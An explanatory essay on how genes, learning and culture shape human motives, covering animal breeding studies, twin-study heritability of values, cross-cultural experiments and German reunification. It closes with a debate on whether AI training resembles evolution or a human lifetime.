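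Researchers first cross-fostered pups between deer mice and oldfield mice and waited until these pups had young of their own. The fostered mice mostly cared for their pups the way their own species does. The exceptions were male deer mice raised by oldfield mice, which licked and retrieved their pups even less than other male deer mice. Whatever caused this, they had not copied their foster fathers.

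The researchers then crossed the species and bred the hybrids with one another, which shuffled the two species' genes into new combinations. They compared the DNA and parenting of 769 second-generation hybrids and found 12 regions of the genome that affected care. Eight had different effects in males and females, so a father's care can evolve partly independently of a mother's. Some regions affected several kinds of care, while others affected only nest building.

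One of the nest-building regions contains the gene for vasopressin, a signalling molecule. The gene was 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of deer mice as in that of oldfield mice. When the researchers put vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents, the animals built less of a nest but otherwise cared for their pups as usual. Reducing the activity of vasopressin neurons in house mice increased nest building. But the gene explains only 6.7% of the variation in nest building among males and 2.9% among females, according to a report quoted in *Mouse fidelity comes down to the genes*.

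*Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* (2025) found that the species have different numbers of four cell types in the preoptic area, which contains the parenting neurons described earlier. Two of these cell types have known functions that could help explain the difference in care. This agrees with Byrnes's claim that innate drives depend on the hypothalamus, though the researchers did not compare the rest of the brain.

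### Selection can work through learning

The tame foxes' attachment to people may still be partly learned. Trut reported that ordinary farm fox cubs begin to show fear at about six weeks old, while cubs from the tame line don't until nine weeks or later. That gives tame cubs longer to get used to people before fear makes them keep away, so selection may have lengthened a sensitive period. The cross-fostering and embryo experiments can't rule out such learning, because all the cubs met people while growing up. It would help to know how a tame-line cub behaves if it first meets a person at six months.

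Sheepdogs inherit a tendency to stalk and chase, but *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background* (2026) stresses that they still need training and early social experience to work well. A dog may inherit a readiness to learn its handler's whistles, but it has to learn what they mean.

These experiments also don't show that human groups differ in their motives for genetic reasons. Belyaev's team allowed only about one male fox in 20 to breed, and selected in the same direction for decades. No human population has a comparable history. A large difference between groups can also have no genetic cause. Deer mice on islands differ greatly in aggression from those on the mainland, but *Behavioral genetics and genomics* reports that the difference had no heritable component when researchers raised the offspring of wild mice in the same laboratory. Researchers can't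 do an equivalent test on people, because they can't raise children from different groups under identical conditions.

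## What does the heritability of values show?

Researchers can't run breeding experiments on people, so they usually study twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds normally grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in their values than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

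### From two correlations to three shares

The simplest twin model divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share due to genetic effects that add together. C is the share due to the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children of the same family alike apart from genes. E is everything else, including separate friends, luck and errors in measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

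r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Here r is the correlation between twins, which is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if one twin's score perfectly predicts the other's. Solving the two equations gives

A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

E = 1 − r(identical)

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, provide some real correlations. They gave German twins aged 7 to 11 short descriptions of people, such as someone who always tries to be polite, and asked how much each person was like them. For conformity, the correlation was 0.40 in identical twins and 0.22 in fraternal twins of the same sex. So

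A = 2 × (0.40 − 0.22) = 0.36

C = 2 × 0.22 − 0.40 = 0.04

E = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60

On this calculation, genes account for 36% of the differences in how much these children value conformity, the shared environment for 4%, and everything else for 60%.

These figures are very imprecise. They come from 138 identical and 132 fraternal pairs, and the formula doubles any error in the difference between the two correlations. A standard 95% confidence interval for A would run from below zero to almost 0.8.

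The formulas can also give impossible answers. For the value the children placed on achievement, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.04, which makes A 0.90 and C −0.41. One possible reason is that some genes have an effect only in combination. Fraternal twins share about half their variable genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes, as Byrnes explains in *Heritability*, so they can be much less than half as similar as identical twins. Chance may also have contributed, since fraternal twins of opposite sexes had a correlation of 0.20 on the same value.

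Of the family's effects, C includes only those that make siblings more alike. If a divorce makes one child cautious and the other reckless, its effect counts towards E, because it made the siblings less alike.

The model also assumes that the environments of identical twins are no more alike than those of fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they are, A comes out too high. Byrnes points out that the assumption still holds if parents treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, since the twins' genes then caused the treatment. Researchers can test the assumption by studying twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer says such tests generally support the assumption, but he still advises some scepticism. A comes out too low when people choose partners who resemble them genetically, because fraternal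 twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic variation.

### Twin studies of values

Most of this research uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values that people in many countries recognise but rank differently. They form two opposed pairs of broader values: self-transcendence (concern for others) versus self-enhancement (the pursuit of status and success), and openness to change versus conservation (conformity, tradition and security).

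Twito and Knafo-Noam's *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but the true range probably extends lower because small estimates are less likely to reach significance. The shared environment generally had a weaker effect than genes, and the unshared environment contributed to every value.

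Twins alone can't show how children come to resemble their parents, so Kandler and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 388 mothers and 249 fathers of their 399 pairs. If parents pass on values by teaching and example, children should resemble them more than their shared genes would predict. The researchers fitted a model that allowed for this, and for the tendency of spouses to have similar values:

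| Value | Genes | Shared environment, including parents' influence | Overlap of genes and parenting | Unshared environment and measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 47% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Benevolence | 40% | 1% | 2% | 57% |
| Self-direction | 39% | 1% | 4% | 56% |
| Conformity | 27% | 11% | 0% | 62% |
| Stimulation | 23% | 9% | 0% | 68% |
| Power | 21% | 16% | 5% | 58% |
| Hedonism | 12% | 13% | 0% | 75% |
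| Security | 0% | 15% | 0% | 85% |

The overlap arises because parents who pass on genes for a trait such as independence may also encourage it at home. For conformity, the model gives a lower genetic share than the simple formula does, mainly because it uses data on more relatives.

Genes explained 26% of the differences in values on average, or 37% after a correction for measurement error. Parents' own influence explained about 1%, and never more than 4%. Most of the effect of the shared environment came from things that twins share with each other but not with their parents, possibly friends and school.

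Parents may still affect what their children value. Nearly all parents may teach that caring for others matters more than having power over them, and both generations in the study ranked benevolence far above power. Teaching that every child receives can change children's average values without making them differ from one another. Two siblings may also react differently to the same parent, which counts as unshared environment in the model.

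Studies of young children disagree about particular values. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2016), in *Values in middle childhood*, used a picture-based test with 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. They estimated genetic shares of 29% for self-transcendence, 47% for self-enhancement and 31% for conservation, but found no genetic effect on openness to change. The German children showed genetic shares of 23% for stimulation and 39% for self-direction, the two values that make up openness. Differences in age, country or test might explain the conflict, but with samples this small it could easily be chance.

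### Belonging and believing

Families have a much larger effect on which religion or party a person belongs to. Byrnes cites a 1990 study that found a strong effect of shared environment on religious affiliation, and a 2012 paper by Hatemi and McDermott that found the same for party identification. The 2012 paper did not find a strong family effect on how liberal or conservative people were overall.

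For a trait like affiliation, identical twins would be only slightly more alike than fraternal twins. If the correlations were 0.80 for identical twins and 0.75 for fraternal twins, A would be 0.10 and C would be 0.70.

Byrnes suggests that people pick a team, such as a political party or religion, from the culture they grow up in and often never switch. A large party or religion has room for many kinds of members, so people can find a place in it that suits their temperament. Local friends may matter as much as parents, though parents choose where the family lives.

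How strongly someone is committed to a religion or party is a different trait from which one they belong to, and its heritability is probably more like that of ideology. Miller notes that measures of religious, political and moral outlook tend to be moderately heritable, often with little effect of the shared environment. If a Catholic family and a Muslim family each adopted one of two identical twins, the twins would very likely belong to different religions as adults. They might still be about equally devout, if devotion depends partly on a temperament they share.

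Religious affiliation also shows that a want can come almost entirely from experience and still last a lifetime. A Catholic's wish to attend Mass rather than Friday prayers comes from upbringing, even when the wish is strong.

### Why DNA studies give lower figures

Twin studies typically put the heritability of human traits at 50% to 60%. Studies that look for the responsible DNA usually test common genetic variants one at a time in a large population, and the effects they detect together explain only perhaps 10% to 30% of the differences between people, depending on the traits and how researchers count. Geneticists call the gap "missing heritability". Either much of the effect comes from rare variants that the usual method misses, or the twin estimates are too high.

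*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first explanation with the complete genomes of 347,630 unrelated British volunteers of European ancestry. The researchers measured 40 million variants, some found in as few as one in 10,000 copies of the DNA at that position. They then estimated how much more alike people were in 34 traits when they happened to share slightly more of these variants. Genes accounted for 28% of the differences between people on average, from 7.5% for number of children to 71% for height.

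For comparison, the researchers also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. Measured DNA variants accounted for about 88% of this family-based estimate, with 68 percentage points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. Most of the missing heritability therefore seemed to be explained.

But the family-based figures averaged only about 33%, well below what twin studies usually report. Scott Alexander recounts in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* (2025) that both sides therefore claimed victory. Those who trust twin studies cited the 88%, while their critics noted that it was 88% of a low family-based figure.

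The geneticist Sasha Gusev, one of the critics, compares the British result with two other studies, each of 14 traits, in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. One, from Iceland, used random differences in which of their parents' variants children inherit. The other, of 23andMe customers, used random differences in how much DNA siblings share, since some pairs share slightly more than half their variable DNA and others slightly less. Because these differences are random, family background can't easily distort the results. Average heritability was about 30% in all three studies. Twin studies of the same traits average 50% to 60%, so Gusev concludes that they overestimate heritability about twofold, probably because they assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins.

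Heritability estimates can depend a great deal on the choice of assumptions. In *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, Gusev compares models of how far people go in education. With data from 982 German families, the estimate was 51% assuming people choose partners based on the partner's education, and 36% assuming they choose based on the partner's social background. In Danish data, the estimate fell from 41% to 10% when Bingley and colleagues allowed for the possibility that identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins. To do this, they had to assume that children share as much of their environment with an aunt or uncle by marriage as with one by blood. That assumption is questionable too, so 10% isn't obviously the right estimate.

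Defenders of twin studies reply that Wainschtein and colleagues designed their study to find out whether rare variants explain the gap, not to determine the exact heritability of each trait. They also argue that the study measured intelligence poorly. The volunteers took only a short reasoning test, with an estimated reliability of 0.61. Alexander reports that correcting for this raises the study's heritability estimate for intelligence from 33% to about 55%. But poor measurement can't explain the low heritability estimates in general, because the estimates were also low for traits that are easy to measure.

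Alexander also thinks the low estimates for physical traits are difficult for the critics to explain. Parents' treatment of twins or people's choice of partners might distort twin estimates for education, but it is hard to see how either could distort the estimates for white blood cell counts. Alexander concludes that the dispute remains open.

Byrnes, writing before the British study appeared, gave a different answer for personality and mental health. He thinks many of the genes involved act in combination. Identical twins share every combination, while unrelated people share very few, so DNA studies that add up separate effects would miss most of this influence. Gusev replies that the sibling method should pick up some of these combinations, yet on average it gave the same 30% as the Icelandic method. For body mass index, though, the sibling method gave 39% to 55%, while methods that ignore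 combinations gave 29% to 34%. Byrnes could also object that the sibling study covered no cognitive or behavioural traits, so it left out the ones he had in mind.

Gusev is probably right that simple twin estimates are too high on average, because three quite different methods agree. It is much less certain how far this applies to values. None of the 34 British traits is a measure of values, and most are physical, such as cholesterol and bone density. The closest are perhaps neuroticism, with a heritability of 18.5%, and whether a person has ever smoked, at 17%. The figure for neuroticism is less than half the roughly 40% that twin and family studies find for the main personality traits. If twin estimates for values are inflated to the same degree, a typical value would have a heritability of perhaps 15% or 20%. That is still well above zero, and the argument about crude rewards doesn't depend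 on the exact number.

### Miller's case against crude rewards

In 2022 Turner and Pope set out shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile produces a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend. After many such events, the person tends to seek out friends in similar situations. Turner and Pope call this lasting tendency a shard, and they think human values consist of shards that grew from crude, genetically specified rewards.

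Miller replied in the same year that the heritability of values refutes this theory. He understood it to mean that genes set up a few simple rewards before birth, much the same in everyone, and that experience shapes the rest of people's values. If so, differences in adult values should come mostly from differences in experience, and heritability should fall as people grow up and gain experience. Instead, it often rises. Miller cites a review that puts the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood, and a study in which the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

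Heritability doesn't rise with age for every trait. A meta-analysis of 21,057 sibling pairs, which Miller also cites, found that the heritability of personality declined slightly with age. Miller's clearest example of a rise is intelligence, which isn't a motive.

Pope was surprised that Miller had read the theory as a blank-slate view. He guessed that genes explain about half the differences between people in a typical trait, including their values. The theory allows innate rewards to differ from person to person, and Pope cited Belyaev's foxes as evidence that they vary within a species. If one child's brain produces more reward for company than another's, the first child will probably come to value friendship more, even though both learned to value it from experience.

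Genes can also change how people learn. Turner gave the example of mathematical skill, which seems to be heritable even though natural selection can hardly have prepared people for algebra. He suggested that genes might affect the settings of the learning process, or how neurons first connect in the areas that later handle mathematics. Genes can also influence learning indirectly, through their effects on the body. A commenter on Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* pointed out that a small, weak person has good reason to fear aggressive people, and might therefore learn to be more anxious. Anxiety would then be heritable partly because body size is heritable.

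Byrnes holds both that adult personality is substantially heritable and that people learn their goals and preferences from scratch. He thinks the second claim helps explain the first. People try different friends, jobs and ideas over a lifetime, and settle into those that suit their innate reward functions. A child whose reward function would make authoritarian politics appealing won't hold such views if nobody around them does, but will probably encounter them eventually. Learning would then make heritability rise with age.

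The update rule from the section on learned wants can show how this works. Suppose that parents give each child a starting value for some activity, V₀, and that the activity itself produces a reward, r, which differs between children for genetic reasons. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value after n experiences is

V = r × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + V₀ × 0.9ⁿ

If r and V₀ vary equally and independently among children, the genetic share of the differences in V is

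(1 − 0.9ⁿ)² ÷ [(1 − 0.9ⁿ)² + (0.9ⁿ)²]

Heritability in this example is 5% after two experiences, 54% after seven and more than 99% after thirty. Real figures would never get so high, because people keep having different experiences and luck. But the example shows that heritability can rise steeply even when genes specify only the strength of one reward.

Parents have trouble competing with such a reward. As Byrnes puts it, a child who enjoys defiant thoughts may get that enjoyment thousands of times a day, each time for exactly the thought that prompted it. Parents might praise good behaviour a few times a day, and the child may not even care for the praise. Rewards can also change with age for reasons other than learning, as sexual desire does at puberty. This explains heritable traits that appear late, which Miller had thought would be difficult for the theory to explain.

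These replies rebut Miller's inference. Heritable values would refute a theory in which everybody has the same rewards and learns in the same way, but Turner, Pope and Byrnes don't hold that theory. But the replies show only that their account could be true. Pope said that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, so the twin results aren't strong evidence for it either. The explanation is also incomplete, because Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward function could make a person receptive to authoritarian ideas or make defiant thoughts enjoyable.

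### Motives that everyone shares

Miller's argument has a further difficulty, which would remain even if twin estimates were perfectly accurate. Write the strength of a motive in one person as

strength = M + G + U,

where M is the part that everyone has, G is the person's difference from the average for genetic reasons, and U is the difference for all other reasons. M is the same for everybody, so it adds nothing to the variance. If G and U are independent,

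heritability = variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of U),

and M has disappeared.

Suppose that M is 80 for the desire for company, and that G and U each have a variance of 9. Heritability is then 50%. It would still be 50% if M were 20, and it would be 50% whether the shared 80 came from an innate drive or from something every child learns, such as that other people bring food and comfort. Identical and fraternal twins would have the same correlations in all these cases, so no twin study, however large, could distinguish between them. The number of fingers on a hand has a low heritability for the same reason.

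The most important drives may have unusually low heritability, because natural selection tends to remove genetic variants that weaken a drive an animal can't survive without. This leaves less genetic variation for a twin study to detect.

A low heritability is therefore as easy to misread as a high one. Security, a value that includes staying healthy and safe, had a heritability of zero among the German children. This means only that genes did not detectably affect which of these children cared about security more than others, so it doesn't show that children have to learn to want safety.

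## How much do culture and upbringing change what people want?

Twin studies miss whatever everyone in a society learns, because they measure only differences among its members. If a motive were much stronger in one country than in another, a twin study in each could find the same heritability, and neither would reveal the gap.

Researchers can see culture's effect on what people want only by comparing societies, but they then have to rule out other explanations, including genes and wealth. Studying neighbouring groups that intermarry helps because they are genetically similar, and studying migrants helps because they change their surroundings but keep their genes. Researchers can also compare similar people whom historical accidents have put under different institutions.

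### Sharing money in fifteen societies

*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) compared 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers using the ultimatum game. One player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer, so the first player would offer as little as possible. University students' average offer is usually 40% to 45%, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time.

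The researchers ran the game with 564 pairs, for stakes of at least a day's wages almost everywhere. Players did not know who their partners were and played only once. Average offers ranged from about 25% to nearly 60%, and in several societies they resembled the way people shared things in daily life:

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Sharing in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not tested with real offers | Whaling crews divide each catch into set portions |
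| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters' meat goes equally to other households |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | A large gift puts the receiver in debt |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share, but many try to avoid it |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families rarely cooperate with one another |

Some Au players turned down offers of more than half the money. This makes sense if accepting a generous gift puts a person under an obligation, but greed and a demand for fairness don't explain it well.

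Two features of a society explained 47% of the variation in average offers: how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating outside the family, and how far they took part in markets and larger communities. This figure is rough because the researchers ranked the societies partly by standing in a line and swapping places until they agreed on the order. They also could not tell whether markets made people generous or the other way round. Only about 12% of the variation in individual offers was between societies, and the rest was within them.

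Genes are unlikely to explain some of the differences. The Achuar and Quichua of one community in Ecuador often intermarry, yet Achuar players offered 43% on average and Quichua players 25%. The researchers paired players at random, so both groups faced the same chance of rejection. But each group had only about 15 players, and other neighbouring peoples with quite different histories played alike.

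A generous offer could come from a wish to be fair or from fear of rejection. To separate these, the researchers also had people in three societies play a version in which the second player had to take whatever the first one gave. Average gifts were 31% among the Orma of Kenya, 32% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and 20% among the Hadza. These were 60% to 86% of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of rejection can't explain most of the giving. But the researcher still knew who gave what, and players may have wanted to look good.

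When the Orma played a game in which people contribute to a common fund, they called it "the harambee game", after the collections their communities hold for roads and schools. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in this game. Wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee. This is a small test, with 24 players in the common-fund game, but it suggests that they had learned what a harambee requires rather than to be more generous in every situation.

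Upbringing probably accounts for part of this learning. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which children who watched someone give generously or selfishly copied the behaviour without being rewarded for it. The effect was still there months later and sometimes carried over to quite different situations.

### East and West Germans

From 1949 to 1990 Germany was two countries, communist in the east and capitalist in the west. The border depended on the positions of the occupying armies, not on what Germans wanted. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used this division to study whether a political system changes what people want from the state. Surveys in 1997 and 2002 asked Germans whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for five groups, including the unemployed, the sick and the old.

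In 1997 people from the east were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to choose the state than westerners with similar incomes, jobs and families. The gap was much larger among older people. It was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, depending on the question, and 21 to 49 points among those born in or before 1930. The oldest group were at least 15 when the war ended, so the effect does not seem to require living under communism from early childhood.

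By 2002 the gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of this change came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones in the survey. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if the gap kept closing at a steady rate, it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification.

The gap hasn't closed at a steady rate. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, easterners were still about 10 points more likely than westerners to want the state to support the sick. At the pace of the previous 15 years, the gap would take almost another century to close. Among people who answered in all three years, it didn't narrow significantly after 2002.

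Young adults born in the 1990s, after the border had gone, were also more likely to want the state to support families if they had an eastern parent, whether or not they were born in the east. Parents may have passed on this attitude by example or teaching, as they often do with religion or party loyalty, but genes could also explain some of the similarity.

Economic interest explains about a quarter of the original gap, since the east was poorer and received money from the rest of the country. The gap with western opinion was less than half as large for easterners who had moved west as for those who stayed. They may have adapted to their neighbours, or people who disliked state control may have been more willing to leave.

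The same kind of selection complicates the whole comparison. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, point out that the two regions already differed before the war, and that a fifth of the east's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who stayed may already have been more supportive of the state. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had answered a similar objection by arguing that selection alone would leave a permanent gap, whereas individual easterners changed their minds. Those changes are good evidence that experience after 1990 mattered, but they don't show that communism caused the entire gap. The gap has narrowed more slowly since 2002, which makes it more plausible that part of what remains existed before communism.

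The survey question was about who should provide financial security, which people on both sides presumably wanted. Easterners had more often come to see the state as the way to get it, so the gap in answers probably doesn't reflect a new basic motive, whatever caused it. Easterners were also 11 points more likely to believe that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life, but this belief explained only a little of the gap.

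### Television and smaller families in Brazil

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) tested whether television serials, or novelas, affected how many children Brazilian women had. It used the fact that the serials reached different parts of Brazil at different times as the Globo network expanded. According to a 2008 draft, the data came from censuses between 1970 and 1991, and families in the serials were much smaller than real Brazilian families.

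Brazilian women in areas that received the television network Globo had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women who already had children stopped sooner. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that Globo had expanded first into places where fertility was lower. They also examined the names parents gave their children and the content of Globo's novelas, and concluded that the novelas had an effect beyond that of television in general.

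The census recorded births, so it cannot show whether Globo's serials made women want fewer children. A woman might have wanted a small family all along and learned from the serials that her neighbours would accept it. Or she might have wanted as many children as before but wanted the characters' way of life more. In these two cases, the serials would have changed what she expected or what she compared her own life with, while her desire for children could have stayed the same. Asking women how many children they wanted, before and after Globo arrived, would have helped to separate these explanations.

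### What most societies agree on

Despite these differences, cultures agree a good deal about which values matter most. *Value hierarchies across cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how people in many countries rank the basic values in Schwartz's scheme. In 83% of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with a common ranking worked out in the study.

A high correlation with the common order still leaves room for disagreement. If a society ranked ten values in the common order but swapped the second and sixth, its rank correlation with that order would still be 0.81. A country could therefore rank achievement where others rank independence and still count as similar.

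Moral rules show a similar pattern. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse predicted in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* reports that they checked this against accounts of 60 societies from more than 600 sources. Curry concluded that everyone shares a common moral code.

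Approving of a behaviour is different from wanting to do it. The Hadza share meat because they fear gossip and exclusion if they don't, and Henrich and colleagues describe hunters who wait outside camp until dark to bring meat home unseen. Even if the Hadza consider sharing good, that doesn't show that a hunter wants to share.

Agreement also doesn't show that the values are innate. Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what a society needs to function, and every society needs its members to get along. Children everywhere could learn this, much as they learn that water quenches thirst. A shared innate concern for other people would also produce the same ranking.

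### Values that have moved apart

The World Values Survey has measured people's values in many countries since 1981. By 2022, answers from 76 countries had moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions, with the largest changes in tolerance and obedience. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the first survey to 18% in the most recent one. In Pakistan, it rose from 32% to 49%.

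Genes can't explain much of a shift this fast, because a country's gene pool changes very little in 40 years. Wealth alone doesn't explain it either. Average income in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

As this example shows, countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. That may be why the divergence is compatible with *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for behavior in ordinary situations. The divergence is also compatible with Schwartz and Bardi's common ranking, because two countries can both put kindness well above power while disagreeing more and more about whether divorce is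 acceptable.

Culture can also affect how far people act on their values. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) reports that divorce was more likely among people who cared about independence and pleasure, and less likely among those who cared about tradition. These personal values had more influence in countries that emphasise autonomy. If personal values are partly heritable, the heritability of divorce could rise when a country places more emphasis on autonomy, even if people's genes and desires stayed the same.

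### A new motive or a new object

Most of these differences could come from the same few drives. For example, everyone may want approval, but someone who grows up among the Aché gets it by giving meat away without boasting, while a Canadian may get it by being tolerant. Experience would then have taught them different ways to satisfy the same desire. Henrich and colleagues think that learning often goes further, and that people come to value a norm, such as treating strangers fairly, as a goal in itself.

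Researchers usually can't distinguish between these possibilities from offers, survey answers and births, because people do the same things in either case while the norm still brings approval. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the approval and see whether the want remains. They could start with a sharing game in which nobody, including the researcher, could ever find out what a player gave.

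One secret gift wouldn't rule out approval as the motive, since a learned want can outlast its reward for a while. Under the update rule with a learning rate of 0.1, the value of an act that no longer brings any reward falls to about 4% of its original level after 30 experiences. If people kept giving in secret long after that, and would learn a new task for the chance to give, approval would be a poor explanation. Even then, they might be imagining what their families would think, which could itself be rewarding.

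Migrants could provide a longer test. Easterners who moved to western Germany chose to go, so they may have differed from those who stayed. Some countries award visas by lottery, which would let researchers compare winners with applicants who stayed at home. If a norm brings no approval in the new country and migrants' attachment to it fades over the years, that attachment probably depended on approval. If the attachment stays just as strong in migrants who have lost touch with everyone who shared the norm, they may have come to value it for its own sake.

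Researchers could also look for a society that lacks a supposedly universal drive. The Machiguenga and Tsimane are the most interesting candidates, because Henrich and colleagues report that they seem to care little about local opinion. But both live mainly in independent family groups, so they may care about approval as much as other people do but seek it only from relatives. An experiment that offered them praise from a brother or parent instead of a stranger could show whether they lack the desire for approval or only want it from family.

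## Does this evidence make AI training resemble a human lifetime?

Experience supplies many of the particular things people want, from a brand of chocolate to a place in a religion. Some AI researchers conclude that childhood is a better guide than natural selection to what an AI system will come to want. Their argument has four steps:

1. Genes mainly specify learning machinery and reward signals.
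2. AI developers likewise specify an architecture (the layout of a network), training objectives and rewards.
3. People's values form during their lifetimes, as this machinery and these rewards meet experience.
4. So the thing to compare with AI training is a human lifetime.

### Pope's argument

People usually compare AI training to evolution as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, points out that natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, a person's success in passing on genes directly and through relatives), but people don't pursue it.

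In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Quintin Pope replies that selection never acted on people's values directly. It acted on genes, which set up a learning process and reward circuits, and these produced the values. Suppose someone already knew how the woman in the first section learns, what her brain rewards and everything she has experienced. Finding out why evolution gave her that brain wouldn't help them predict what she wants:

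P(values | learning process, rewards, experience, evolution) = P(values | learning process, rewards, experience)

In practice nobody knows a person's whole reward function, so thinking about evolution can still help researchers guess what is in it.

Pope also thinks a lifetime works more like AI training than evolution does. Training adjusts a network's connections directly, as learning adjusts the brain's, while selection can change only the genes that set up the learning. He also argues that people provide far more evidence than evolution, because researchers can study billions of living people with somewhat different rewards and upbringings, whereas the human species evolved once. This overstates the contrast, because people share most of their reward function and selection has shaped every other species too.

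His best argument is that evolution failed to make humans value genetic fitness because early humans had no concept of it. None of them could value it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Alex Turner made the same point about reward, which can't teach someone to value genetic fitness if they never think about it. Everyone forms concepts of food and other people early in life, so these are much easier to value. The use of contraception is therefore weak evidence about whether a learner can come to value something it does have a concept of.

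In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also argued that everyone learns from birth in the world they actually live in. On this view, a modern person and a Stone Age person are more like two networks trained on different data than like one network trained in one environment and released into another, which is how people often describe modern humans. A critic answered that this is hardly reassuring, because an AI's values would then depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

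In 2022 Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, and evolution about 4%. The rest went to other sources, including economics and experiments on AI. He later wrote that his weights had shifted a lot towards the experiments, which makes the comparisons with human learning and evolution less important.

Pope and Turner infer from human learning that people's values have much in common with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, and Pope doubts that gaining great power would change this. But people don't simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family. An AI might likewise come to value things that accompanied its rewards during training, whether or not its developers intended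 it to. Pope says his argument does not show that it is easy to align an AI, meaning to get it to want what people intend.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, he drew the practical lesson that AI should, as far as possible, form its values through the same process as people do. Nobody can list everything people care about, and copying the process might reproduce values that a list would leave out.

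### How much of a head start evolution gave people

The first step of the argument is doubtful if people are born with much of what they will ever know or want. Zador thinks that genes encode much of animal behaviour as compressed wiring rules. Others propose "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex resembles a network that evolution has already trained and childhood only adapts. A lifetime would then correspond only to the last part of AI training. Steven Byrnes rejects evolutionary pretraining in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) because he thinks the cortex starts out useless.

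Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that AI training falls somewhere between human evolution and a person's learning. He said that language models start as random numbers, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs.

Amodei was trying to explain why models need so much text. They train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear 146 million words. A trillion words is nearly 7,000 times as many.

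Evolution can't have closed this gap by storing the missing knowledge in genes. The part of the genome that selection appears to preserve holds about 60 megabytes, while a trillion words of plain text take up several million. But evolution could have found better learning rules or a more useful initial brain layout. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, which a word count leaves out. All of these could make people learn faster without giving them any particular desire.

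The first step also holds if many skills are innate, because it concerns motives. A colt that walks within hours of birth still has to learn which field has the best grass. The step holds if there are many innate drives too, as long as they work by determining what is rewarding.

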